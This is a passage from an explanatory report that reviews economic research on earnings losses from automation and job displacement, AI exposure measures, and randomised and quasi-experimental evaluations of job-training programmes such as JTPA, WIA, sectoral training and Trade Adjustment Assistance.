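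Bessen, Goos and colleagues showed in *Firm-Level Automation* (2020) that automating firms generally grow faster than other firms, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. The researchers instead relied on the timing of bursts of automation. Employment growth at automating firms slows markedly around a burst.

After a firm automated, workers who had been there for at least three years became more likely to leave. Over five years, they lost an average of 9 percent of one year's pay. Daily wages hardly changed, so the loss came from days without work. State benefits replaced only part of it. Older workers and those at small firms lost more. Spending on computers had no such effect. The 9 percent average includes people who kept their jobs. If one worker in ten had borne the whole loss, each of them would have lost nine-tenths of a year's pay.

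Occupations can also shrink slowly across many firms. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) added up the 1986 to 2013 earnings of Swedes who were working in 1985. They counted an occupation as declining if US employment in it had fallen by at least 25 percent since the mid-1980s. Those occupations mostly did badly in Sweden too.

In Sweden, people who started in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less over the period than others of the same age, sex, education, income and region, and about 2 percent less than people in similar occupations and industries. Many avoided larger losses by changing occupation. The lowest-earning third within each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent. Longer unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time that people in declining occupations lost, and retraining for just under a tenth. Sweden's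 heavy spending on helping people find new work may have kept the losses down, although the same researchers found similarly modest average losses in noisier US data.

Losses are far larger for people who leave a failing firm after many years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied state records from Pennsylvania in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). The workers had been with their employers since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986 as those firms declined, according to a companion article, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993). Compared with similar workers who kept their jobs throughout, they lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings a year in the long term. The losses began before they left and varied only slightly with age and sex.

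The clerk's fall from $60,000 to $45,000 is also a loss of 25 percent. The table applies each study's average to her old salary.

| Study | Whom the average covers | Loss a year on a $60,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch automating firms | Everyone with three years at the firm, including those who stayed | About $1,100 for five years |
| Swedish declining occupations | Everyone in the occupation in 1985, including those who stayed | $1,200 to $3,000 for 28 years |
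| Pennsylvania's declining firms | Only long-serving workers who left | $15,000 in the long term |

Much of the difference arises because the two averages cover different groups of workers. The clerk has already lost her job, so the Pennsylvania figure is the best guide for her. The Dutch figure suits a colleague who has only heard that the firm is buying the software. The Pennsylvania firms were in trouble for many reasons, including a deep recession, so the study measures the cost of losing a long-held job, not of automation specifically. In *Automatic Reaction*, an early version of the Dutch study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues concluded that automation works more gradually than mass layoffs and displaces far fewer people.

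Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of important patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, then followed US workers' earnings from 1978 to 2016. Technologies that replaced routine tasks lowered the earnings of people who did those tasks, in offices as well as factories, whatever their age or education. More than half of the loss came from people who changed employers and took a large pay cut. Earnings rose for other workers in the same industry.

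Technologies that helped with the more complex tasks also lowered the pay of people already in the job, especially older and better-paid workers, while newcomers earned more. Kogan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the experienced workers' skills were suited to the old tools. In Germany, by contrast, an earlier study they cite found that industrial robots raised the earnings of existing workers and hurt new entrants. New technology can therefore hurt people who never get a job as well as those who lose one.

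### Why the losses last, and for whom

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) found in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* that 70 percent of displaced workers moved to firms that generally paid as well as their old employer or better, yet their own wages fell substantially. More than half of the wage loss came from losing a particularly good match between worker and employer. Retraining can teach a skill that many employers want, but it may not replace that kind of match.

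Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that displaced workers who moved almost directly to another job lost no earnings on average, while those who were jobless for a long time suffered large losses that lasted for years. People who had a spell without work also tended to end up at lower-paying firms. Employers probably hire the strongest candidates first, so getting everyone into work quickly would not necessarily remove the losses. Still, the result favours programmes that help people find a job over long courses that keep them out of work without improving their chances.

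Losses from displacement vary widely between workers. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*, examined firms that closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005 and found that a minority of workers with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average loss. Birinci, Park and See (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement*, used Canadian records that give the reason each worker left and found that people who were laid off lost more, and for longer, than those who quit around the same time. Studies that combine the two groups therefore understate the losses from being laid off.

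A government would struggle to identify the hardest-hit workers in advance from their age and schooling alone. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, a study of Swedish records, reports that earnings losses vary as much among people of the same age and education as between such groups. The largest losses fall on workers who were already vulnerable.

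The harm went beyond lost wages. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched records of male workers in Pennsylvania to death records up to 2006 and found higher death rates among displaced men.

Meade argued that a person with property could hold out for a better job. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews studies that test a similar idea. People with more savings search for longer and suffer less financial distress, but one study found that severance pay worth two months' earnings did not meaningfully raise workers' next wage. Longer unemployment benefits raised later wages by 0.5 percent in Austria and lowered them in Germany. A capital stake worth several years' pay might have a larger effect, but the evidence so far suggests that displaced workers would gain more from the income than from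 extra bargaining power.

In the same review, displaced workers who moved into jobs that demanded more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less demanding jobs never did. This is encouraging for retraining, but the workers who moved up may have been more able to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that retraining would produce the same recovery.

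### Where the robots went

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) measured the effect of industrial robots on places rather than on individual workers. It divided the United States into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. US industry added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, but car makers and a few other industries bought most of them, so some zones received many more than others.

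Each zone's exposure depended on its mix of industries before the robots arrived. If car plants employed 10 percent of a zone's workers and the car industry added 20 robots per thousand of its workers, the zone's exposure would be about 2 robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the industry figures from European countries that were ahead in robotics, so that events specific to US industries would not distort them. They also checked that exposed zones were not already following different trends between 1970 and 1990.

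One more robot per thousand workers in a local area lowered the share of its population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area that had no robots. About six jobs were lost for each robot. The losses spread from factories to construction, shops and personal services because people with less money bought less locally. In the automation-tax model, ten competing firms faced the same effect, because each layoff left the other firms with fewer customers.

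National losses were smaller than local ones because the rest of the country gained from cheaper goods and from the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. These national estimates depend on assumptions about how commuting zones trade with one another, while the local estimates come directly from comparing zones.

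Telephone operators worked in every city and held a small share of the jobs in each, but robots eliminated a larger share of jobs in a few places. Retraining in a car-making town would have sent people to look for work in shops and building firms that were also cutting jobs. A national fund would have paid a dividend there, but no larger than the one it paid in places that lost nothing. Workers can also move away, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that experienced operators were more likely to move after their city switched to dial service. Location affects workers' losses after other kinds of layoff too. A Swedish study that Manning and Aguirre review found that workers in thinly populated areas lost substantially more than those in dense ones.

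### Which tasks the machine takes

Automation can also raise pay in the occupation it changes. Autor and Thompson compare two US jobs that 40 years ago looked equally likely to disappear. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled accounts, while inventory clerks counted stock, kept records and worked out prices. Computers took over much of the routine work in both. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39 percent and their employment has fallen by 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13 percent and their employment has grown by 175 percent.

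Software affected accounting clerks and inventory clerks differently because it automated different tasks. In accounting, it took over filing and simple arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and employers paid them more. In stockrooms, scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that had once needed training, leaving the counting and shelving. More people could do that work, and they accepted lower pay. Total pay, which reflects both wages and the number of workers, fell by about 5 percent for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks.

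Autor and Thompson studied 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They judged how much expertise each task required from the words in its description, reasoning that specialised tasks need rarer vocabulary. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, but its employment tended to fall. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations that lost tasks tended to lose both jobs and pay.

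These results are for occupations, so they don't show what happened to individual workers. The 39 percent rise covers the accounting clerks who were in the job at the end and leaves out those who left because they could not do the harder work. In Kogan and colleagues' data, too, average pay in an occupation fell much less than the earnings of the people who had started in it.

The finding means that a list of jobs AI will change is a poor guide to who needs to retrain for a new one. Some workers on the list will earn more if they stay and learn the difficult part of their current job. The clerk's invoice software might leave a few people handling disputes with suppliers at higher pay than before, and a short course in that work could be worth more to her than learning a new trade. If the software settled the disputes and left only the scanning, her job would become easier to get and would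 pay less.

Automation's effect on the same kind of work can change over time. Amazon's inventory systems once made warehouse work simpler, and the robots it now plans to install could leave fewer jobs but make them more technical and better paid.

### What AI has done so far

Researchers who study AI usually start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) argues that exposure measures potential, and that the same score can mean different things for two people in one occupation. Junior workers tend to do a narrow set of tasks, and AI may be able to do most of them, while senior workers do more kinds of work, some of which still needs human judgment.

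In *AI and Jobs* (August 2025), Eckhardt and Goldschlag used five measures of exposure to look for an effect of AI on US employment, and found little. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations in unusual numbers. On two of the five measures, though, unemployment rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

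Exposed workers are better educated and better paid than others, so their unemployment might have risen less for reasons unrelated to AI. Only about 9 percent of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services at the time. The result is therefore good evidence against mass displacement by early 2025, but weak evidence about what has happened since.

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used data from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations, but not in less exposed ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, by contrast, found unemployment creeping up among young people whether or not their occupations were exposed. The two studies measure different things. A graduate who gives up looking for office work and takes a job in a café is not unemployed, but does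 not appear on the payroll of an exposed occupation. If firms are mostly adjusting by hiring fewer beginners, most of the affected workers were never laid off.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) reports that between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million people lost jobs they had held for at least three years. That is 746,000 more, a rise of nearly 30 percent, than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of the 3.3 million had found work. The count includes losses from every cause, such as closures and weak demand, so it doesn't measure how many people lost their jobs to AI.

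### Exposed workers who are poorly placed to move

Manning and Aguirre asked which exposed workers would cope worst if they lost their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9 percent of the US workforce, on four things the displacement studies link to recovery: workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, local population density, and how many are 55 or older. They call the combined score adaptive capacity.

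The quarter of occupations most exposed to AI employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, many of them managers and professionals with savings and transferable skills. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity, and most of them do clerical and administrative work. Their share of the workforce is highest in college towns and state capitals in the Midwest and Mountain West, though big cities have more of them in total.

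The size of the vulnerable group depends heavily on how the researchers define it. Manning and Aguirre's figure is 3.3 million, or 2.5 percent of the workforce, in the abstract for the academic book version, which covers 300 occupations. The January 2026 working paper has the larger number. Both versions score whole occupations, so a 30-year-old clerk in Chicago with a year's savings would get the same score as a 60-year-old clerk in a small town with none. The Swedish finding that losses vary widely within groups suggests that these scores miss a great deal of the variation among workers.

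*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of measures of jobs' exposure to AI, argues that these scores leave out what workers want automated, and so predict too much displacement in jobs where workers control how the work is done. Clerks may have little of that control.

Changing the exposure measure can also change who appears to need help. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026) presents an index based partly on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. On this index, 0.5 percent of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 4.7 percent on a standard measure. Most of the difference arises because Claude's users are disproportionately highly paid office workers. A government that used the new index to choose whom to retrain would spend more of its money on lawyers and financial analysts.

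## Randomised trials of job training

Comparing people who took a training course with people who did not is a poor way to find out whether the course leads to better-paid work. Suppose 100 laid-off clerks hear about a course and 50 apply. Two years later the applicants earn $50,000 on average and the rest earn $45,000. Much of that gap may exist because the applicants were more determined or had more help at home with their children.

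Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing lots among the 50 applicants. If the 25 who win a place later earn an average of $50,000 a year and the 25 who lose earn $49,000, the best estimate is that the course raised earnings by $1,000 a year. The draw tends to balance the two groups on age and schooling, and also on traits that surveys don't record, such as determination. With only 25 people in each group, chance can still make one group earn more than the other, so the largest trials enrolled thousands of people.

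Applicants who are randomly turned away from a programme may find training elsewhere. The trial then measures what the programme adds to the courses already available, which can be much less than the benefit of training compared with no training. The result also applies only to people similar to those who applied.

### The Job Training Partnership Act trial

In the 1980s an expert panel reviewed evaluations of training under the 1973 act and concluded that only a randomised experiment could give a reliable answer. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The National JTPA Study* (1993), the Labor Department then became the first federal agency to run one on an established national programme. Between November 1987 and September 1989, researchers randomly assigned 20,601 applicants in 16 areas to either a group that could enrol or a control group that could not enrol for 18 months. All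 had applied to the part of the programme that served poor adults and young people. The trial did not cover the separate funding for displaced workers.

The table gives the effect on earnings over the first 18 months.

| Group | Effect of being offered a place | As a percentage | Estimated effect for those who enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 22 and over | +$539 | +7.2% | +$873 |
| Men aged 22 and over | +$550 | +4.5% | +$935 |
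| Young women out of school | −$182 | −2.9% | −$294 |
| Young men out of school | −$854 | −7.9% | −$1,356 |

Only the women's gain and the young men's loss were statistically significant. Almost all of the young men's loss was among the quarter who had previously been arrested, and the researchers had doubts about that estimate. The effect on the other young men was negligible.

The last column is larger because many people who won a place never took it up. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers spread the same total gain over fewer people:

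$$\text{effect per enrollee}=\frac{\text{effect per offer}}{\text{enrolment rate with offer}-\text{enrolment rate without}}$$

For women, dividing the $539 effect of an offer by the difference in enrolment of about 62 percentage points gives an estimated effect of $873 on enrollees. This calculation assumes that an offer did nothing for people who never enrolled. About half of them got some minor help, so the true effect on enrollees probably lies between the two figures.

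Jacobs later wrote that this trial found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, but the trial's own report shows a significant earnings gain for women. It also shows significant rises in the share who worked at some time during the 18 months, of 2.1 percentage points for women and 2.8 for men. The final results, at 30 months, were better. Olson (1994), in *Young Dropouts Benefit Little From J.T.P.A., Study Finds*, reported that women who took part had gained $1,837, or 15 percent, and men $1,599, or 8 percent. The adults' gains exceeded the cost of training them, but the researchers detected no gain for young people.

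*Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, uses Social Security records to track earnings for five years. Its results fit a verdict of "no effect" only in the fifth year. Women selected at random for the programme earned $300 to $600 a year more than the control group in each of the first four years. Men earned $300 to $500 more, and the difference was statistically significant for three years. In the fifth year no group's gain was statistically significant, but the women still earned about $6,600 against $6,200, a gap no smaller than in some earlier years. The gain may well have lasted, though the data were too noisy to confirm it. The Labor Department made a similar objection to GAO at the time.

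The training lasted three or four months and cost about $2,400 a person, so large gains in earnings were unlikely. Its effect on adults was small but probably worth the money.

### The Workforce Investment Act trial

Job centres under the 1998 act offered three levels of help: self-service computers and job listings, then "intensive services" (mainly one-to-one help from a counsellor, plus skills assessments and workshops), then vouchers for courses. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes a trial of the two upper levels in 28 areas. The researchers also chose those areas at random, so the results can represent the whole country, unlike those from the earlier trial's 16 areas.

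Between November 2011 and April 2013 the researchers randomly assigned about 35,000 job seekers to self-service only, self-service with counselling, or the full package. The limits on the first two groups lasted 15 months. People in those groups could still pay for training themselves or find another grant.

Within 30 months, 50 percent of the people eligible for the full package had started some kind of training, as had 41 percent of those offered counselling and 34 percent of those left to help themselves. Access to the act's training money therefore raised enrolment by only 9 percentage points over counselling alone. If a course added $3,000 to each trainee's earnings, that difference would raise the group's average by $270, too little to detect amid ordinary variation in pay.

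Mathematica found that access to training funding produced no earnings gain over 30 months. Customers with access tended to earn slightly less than the others at first, while more of them were studying, and later caught up but did not move ahead. Mathematica calls the result inconclusive but thinks a later gain unlikely, because most trainees had finished well before the follow-up ended. The trial is only weak evidence that training fails, since people could already find other courses and grants, but it is better evidence that job-centre training vouchers added little to those options.

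This may be partly because about one in five trainees with the full package left a course without finishing it, and only 41 percent of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. Some of the jobs people train for also pay badly. Jacobs cites research by David Deming and colleagues suggesting that about 40 percent of participants in the successor programme train for low-wage support roles, often as nursing assistants earning less than $25,000 a year.

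Counselling did better. Self-reported earnings over 30 months were $7,100, or 20 percent, higher for customers who could see a counsellor than for those who had only self-service. Official employment records put the gain at $3,300, or 7 percent, over 36 months. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because the records cover everyone in the trial and do not depend on memory, although they miss self-employment and informal work. Both gains were well above the cost of the counselling.

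The gain is surprisingly large given that counselling added an average of 27 minutes of one-to-one help per customer. Counsellors may have raised earnings partly by influencing which courses people chose. Among those who trained, 91 percent of the group with counsellors took a vocational course, compared with 86 percent of the self-service group, and more of the group with counsellors earned a credential. The clerk might gain more from an hour with someone who knows which local courses lead to jobs than from a voucher.

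### Sectoral training programmes

A sectoral training programme screens applicants, trains them for jobs that local employers need to fill, and helps place them in those jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations covering eight such programmes and 6,465 people. In each evaluation, places were assigned at random among applicants who had already passed the screening.

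The table shows how being offered a place affected average earnings. Four local organisations, including Per Scholas, an IT training charity in New York, used the WorkAdvance model.

| Programme | Trainees and training | Year 2 | Latest result in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three programmes | Low-income adults, for office, health, IT and manual work | +29% | Year 2 only |
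| WorkAdvance, all four providers | Low-income adults, 2 to 32 weeks | +14% | +12% in year 6 |
| Per Scholas within WorkAdvance | Low-income adults, 15 weeks for IT | +26% | $28,661 in total over five years |
| Project QUEST, San Antonio | Mostly Hispanic women, one to three years at college for health jobs | Slight loss | +15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | Ages 18 to 24, six months of classes and a six-month internship | +39% | +34% in year 5 |

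The gains from earlier programmes had usually faded, so the last column matters most. Project QUEST's trainees lost a little income while they studied and had no reliable gain until the fourth year. Their advantage then reached 21 percent in the sixth year and was still 15 percent in the eleventh. The evaluation included fewer than 400 people, so its yearly figures are less precise than those for WorkAdvance or Year Up, which each had more than 2,500.

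These percentages are relative to low earnings. WorkAdvance's control group earned an average of $14,636 a year in the second and third years, counting people with no earnings, and the offer of a place added $1,965. The programme's net cost per person ranged from $4,459 at Per Scholas to $7,527 at St. Nick's Alliance, another New York provider. Year Up cost more, at $23,135 per person, and returned $38,484 to society within five years.

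An ownership scheme would need far more money up front to pay the same amount. At a 4 percent return, a dividend of $1,965 a year takes about $49,000 of assets per person. The assets would remain, though, and would keep paying dividends to people who were ill, retired or out of work.

### Why sectoral training raised pay

WorkAdvance raised the number of quarters in which people worked by 5 percent and their earnings by 13 percent, so most of the gain in earnings came from better jobs. By the fifth and sixth years the effect on employment had disappeared, but the effect on earnings remained.

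The programme raised the share of people working in their target industry from 21 to 45 percent, and earnings tended to rise more at providers that trained people for better-paid industries. Per Scholas trained people for IT support, which paid Americans an average of about $49,000 a year, and its trainees gained the most. St. Nick's moved more people into pest control and hazardous waste work, but those industries paid about the same as the ones its applicants would have entered anyway, and its trainees' earnings did not rise.

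Entry to a better-paid industry probably does not explain all of the trainees' earnings gains. Katz and colleagues calculate that, for it to do so, a job in the target industry would have to raise earnings by about $10,500 a year. In the control group, people who had found such jobs on their own earned only about $5,000 more than those who had not. Trainees may have reached better employers within the industry or learned skills that are useful outside it, although errors in recording who worked where could also explain part of the discrepancy.

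Credentials are one likely source of the rest. At Per Scholas, the share of people with a certificate relevant to the industry rose from 8 to 54 percent. Employers have reason to provide too little training of this kind, because rivals can use the same skills and may hire the worker after another firm has paid to train her. Low-paid workers often cannot afford the training themselves.

Under that account, gains should last. If the programmes had only trained people for jobs with a temporary shortage of workers, others would have trained for the same jobs and the higher pay would have disappeared. Gains that lasted five to eleven years favour the first explanation. A trial in Uganda, which Katz and colleagues cite, also found that courses leading to portable certificates produced more lasting gains than equally long training inside a firm. But a certificate is not enough by itself. Pathways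 to Healthcare, an Arizona college programme for health workers, greatly increased the number of credentials but had produced no detectable rise in earnings by the third year.

Applicants typically had to read and do mathematics at a level between sixth and tenth grade, and some had to pass a drug test or hold a high-school diploma. The control group passed the same screening, so unlike the other factors, screening cannot explain why trainees earned more. It can explain why the training worked for this group, since trainees arrived able to keep up and motivated enough to sit through the interviews. It may also have reassured employers who would otherwise have ignored these applicants.

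Programme staff also vouched for trainees and found them openings. WorkAdvance offers a rough test of whether this help was enough without training. Two of its four providers at first tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before any training, but they were disappointed and switched to training first. Later participants seem to have gained more, but people were not randomly assigned to the two approaches, and the difference could be due to chance.

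The results of sectoral programmes seem at odds with those of the Workforce Investment Act trial, where counselling helped and training money did not. The programmes differed in who chose the course. Job-centre customers used a voucher to choose from a long list, while sectoral programmes asked employers what they needed, chose occupations on that basis and trained a whole group for them. Customers without a voucher could also often find a similar course elsewhere, but few people could get training like Per Scholas's outside the programme.

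### What happened when programmes expanded

WorkAdvance was an attempt to spread sectoral training, and only one of its four providers, Per Scholas, had a mature programme. In the second and third years, trainees' earnings gains were 31 percent at Per Scholas, 12 percent at Towards Employment in Ohio, 6 percent at Madison Strategies in Tulsa, and zero at St. Nick's. The gains at Towards Employment and Madison Strategies were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

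Year Up's results held up better as the programme grew. A first trial of 143 people found an earnings gain of 34 percent in the third year, and the later national trial found 41 percent. The first figure is unreliable because members of the control group could reapply, and about 30 percent of them entered the programme.

Later trials had mixed results. An Illinois manufacturing programme raised second-year earnings by 28 percent. Besides the Arizona programme, three others that trained people for health jobs had no detectable effect on earnings through three years. They were local programmes in San Diego and Seattle and the federal Health Profession Opportunity Grants, which MDRC, the organisation that evaluated WorkAdvance, describes as serving welfare recipients. Katz and colleagues note that people in these three trials received little more training than their control groups did, and that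 the jobs seem to have paid less than those Project QUEST aimed at. So a sectoral programme can't be relied on to raise earnings unless it gives people training they would not otherwise get, for jobs that pay well.

Such jobs are limited in number, which may be the hardest constraint on expanding these programmes. A programme that places 300 people a year in a city's IT departments might not place 3,000. None of the sectoral trials measured what happened to the workers who would otherwise have filled the jobs, though the models of crowding out suggest some of them were worse off. A French trial of job-search help for young people tested this by randomising across areas as well as individuals, which let researchers measure the effect on job seekers who got no help. Much of the gain was offset by losses among those job seekers in areas with high unemployment, but not in areas where unemployment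 was low.

Expanding the programmes would also mean admitting people they now turn away. Katz and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for these people, and suggest sending weaker applicants through a preparatory programme first.

### How far the results reach displaced workers

Of these trials, only the Workforce Investment Act trial admitted people specifically because they had lost a job. Even in that trial, about a quarter of the combined sample had not worked in the previous five years, and 30 percent were receiving unemployment benefits. It also excluded workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose jobs to imports. Hardly any of the evidence from randomised trials therefore concerns people who, like the clerk, lost a steady job.

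The clerk would probably pass the sectoral programmes' screening, and training of six months or less would suit someone who cannot afford years at college. But the programmes raised earnings largely by getting people into industries where employers had seldom considered them. The clerk can already get a job at $45,000, and her problem is that her experience has lost its value. If she gained $1,965, the WorkAdvance average, she would recover 13 percent of her $15,000 loss. If she gained the same percentage as WorkAdvance participants did on average, she would earn about $5,900 more and recover 39 percent. No trial shows which estimate is closer, or whether she would gain at all.

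The choice of occupation would matter more to her than to the people in the trials. Common jobs for people whom WorkAdvance placed in its target industries included truck driver, pest control worker and personal care aide. In 2013 to 2015, truck drivers averaged about $30,000 a year, pest control workers $27,000 and personal care aides $13,000. Pay has risen since, but of the jobs the programme commonly led to, only those in IT would clearly pay more than she can earn without the programme.

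A displaced worker who retrains for IT may lose her job to automation again. The largest gains in the trials came from Per Scholas and Year Up, which prepared people for entry-level IT, business and finance jobs, and Jacobs thinks AI most threatens occupations whose tasks people do almost entirely on a computer. Per Scholas has adapted to the market before, moving from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and its trainees gained both times. But it had several years to make that change, and trainees who finish a course just before the work disappears would have to retrain to benefit from an updated one.

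## Studies comparing displaced workers with and without retraining

Because the randomised trials enrolled so few people who had lost steady jobs, most evidence on retraining them comes from the records of ordinary programmes. The workers in those records were not randomly assigned to training, so researchers have to construct a comparison group, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

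### Matching and quasi-random assignment

The more common method is matching. If the clerk takes a bookkeeping course, a researcher looks for another laid-off clerk of the same age, schooling and former pay who got only help with job search. The difference in their later earnings, averaged over thousands of such pairs, is the estimated gain:

$$\text{estimated gain}=\text{true gain}+B$$

*B* is the gap in earnings that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had trained. Matching removes only the part of *B* that comes from recorded traits. If determined people are more likely to enrol, *B* is positive and the course looks better than it is, but if people enrol because no employer will hire them, *B* is negative and the course looks worse.

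People also tend to enrol after an unusually bad year. Suppose a worker who normally earns $40,000 has her hours cut, earns $30,000, takes a course and then returns to $40,000. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the $10,000 increase to the course, though she would probably have regained it anyway. Economists call the fall in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. Comparing her with someone who did not retrain but whose pay fell by the same amount solves the problem, unless her fall was temporary and the other person's was not.

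Studies that use quasi-random assignment compare workers whose applications happened to go to stricter or more lenient officials. Suppose chance decides which of two officials handles a laid-off worker's application, and one approves 70% of applications while the other approves 50%. If workers assigned to the lenient official later earn $1,000 a year more on average, the effect per extra approval is $1,000 divided by 0.20, or $5,000 a year. The Job Training Partnership Act trial used the same division to turn the effect of an offer of training into an effect per trainee.

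This method accounts for hidden traits such as determination, because both officials receive the same mix of people. It still requires that officials affect earnings only through their approvals. If a lenient official also gave better career advice, the training would look more effective than it is. The result also applies only to the 20 applicants in every 100 on whom the two officials would disagree, and the effect on clear-cut cases could be quite different.

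*What Works for the Unemployed?*, a 2023 Danish study by Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, found that simple comparisons of trained and untrained workers can understate the benefits of training. The study used the near-random assignment of job seekers to caseworkers, some of whom sent many more people to courses than others did. Classroom training raised employment by about 25 percent two years after the job loss. An ordinary statistical comparison gave a much worse result because the people who went into training had poorer prospects in ways the records missed. People whose occupations were exposed to offshoring gained the most.

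### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the longest-running US programme for displaced workers, helped people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress created it in 1962 and rebuilt it in 1974, and the Labor Department stopped accepting new applications in July 2022, when the programme's legal authority lapsed. A group of laid-off workers, or someone acting for them, would file a petition, and a Labor Department investigator would decide whether rising imports or a move of production abroad had caused the layoffs. If so, the workers could get up to three years of training, and extended unemployment benefits while they studied.

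The clerk would have got nothing from the programme, because she lost her job to software, not imports. A similar programme for automation would need investigators to decide whether a machine had caused a layoff, which is harder to establish than a rise in imports. Even with the simpler imports test, the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

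The two main studies of the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme disagree about its effects. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) is the earlier one, and was commissioned by the Labor Department. The researchers matched participants in 26 states with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance but had not joined the programme, and interviewed both groups by telephone twice. Participants worked less than the comparison group at first, largely because many of them were in class, and they were still earning less in the fourth year. The researchers found that the programme had little effect on whether people were either working or studying.

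The later study, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* by the economist Benjamin Hyman (2018), used the quasi-random assignment of petitions to Labor Department investigators. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so two groups laid off from the same industry could have different chances of getting help. Hyman linked both successful and failed petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 workers over 20 years.

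Workers who used the programme gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain, and the rest came from working more. But the yearly advantage shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

Hyman attributes the conflict mainly to timing. Schochet and colleagues sampled manufacturing workers who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Those who trained for two or three years returned to look for work during the worst recession in decades, while many comparison workers had found jobs before it started. The study followed people for only four years, so it ended while the job market was still weak. Hyman's 20 years of data cover both strong and weak job markets.

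The comparison groups differed too. Someone who claimed unemployment insurance in 2005 but didn't join the programme may already have had a job in view, and matching on age and past pay would not reveal that. In Hyman's study, chance largely decided who got help. The length of the follow-up probably explains less than it seems to, because Hyman found large early gains that later faded, so a four-year study should have caught some of the best years. The recession and the hidden differences between participants and other claimants are therefore more likely causes of the poor result in 2012.

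Hyman's design is stronger, but it has limits. It measures the effect only on groups with borderline petitions, and Hyman had to infer which workers in an approved group took up the benefits. Employers who know that their workers will qualify may also be more willing to lay them off.

Even if Hyman is right, the programme was expensive. On average, training cost $10,000 a year and extended benefits cost $15,000 a year, or $50,000 for someone who used both for two years. That is about what the worker gained. Hyman estimates a yearly rate of return between 0 and 9.1 percent and considers this a lower bound, partly because some of these workers might otherwise have claimed disability benefits.

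A gain of $50,000 also covers only part of a typical loss. The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy group at the Brookings Institution, estimates that a typical displaced worker with long service earns about $220,000 less before retirement than if she had kept her job. The loss is smaller for people who find similar work and much larger for those who have to change industry or occupation, which retraining usually prepares them to do.

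Hyman attributes the fading gains to skills that went out of date. The programme did not raise workers' level of formal education, and 62 percent of its courses led to vocational qualifications that took less time than a typical college degree. The gains faded only in states where the training was short, and the longer courses in Project QUEST's trial also had lasting effects.

Training also seems to have helped people leave places with little work. In counties with above-average unemployment, workers who got help were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Such help could be useful in towns where robots have replaced many workers.

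### Retraining workers in AI-exposed jobs

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied whether job-centre training works for people whose old jobs AI could do. They used records of more than 1.6 million periods of training under the 1998 and 2014 workforce acts, covering 2012 to 2023. They scored each occupation's AI exposure using human ratings of how well machine learning could do its tasks. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were the most common trainees from the most exposed fifth of occupations.

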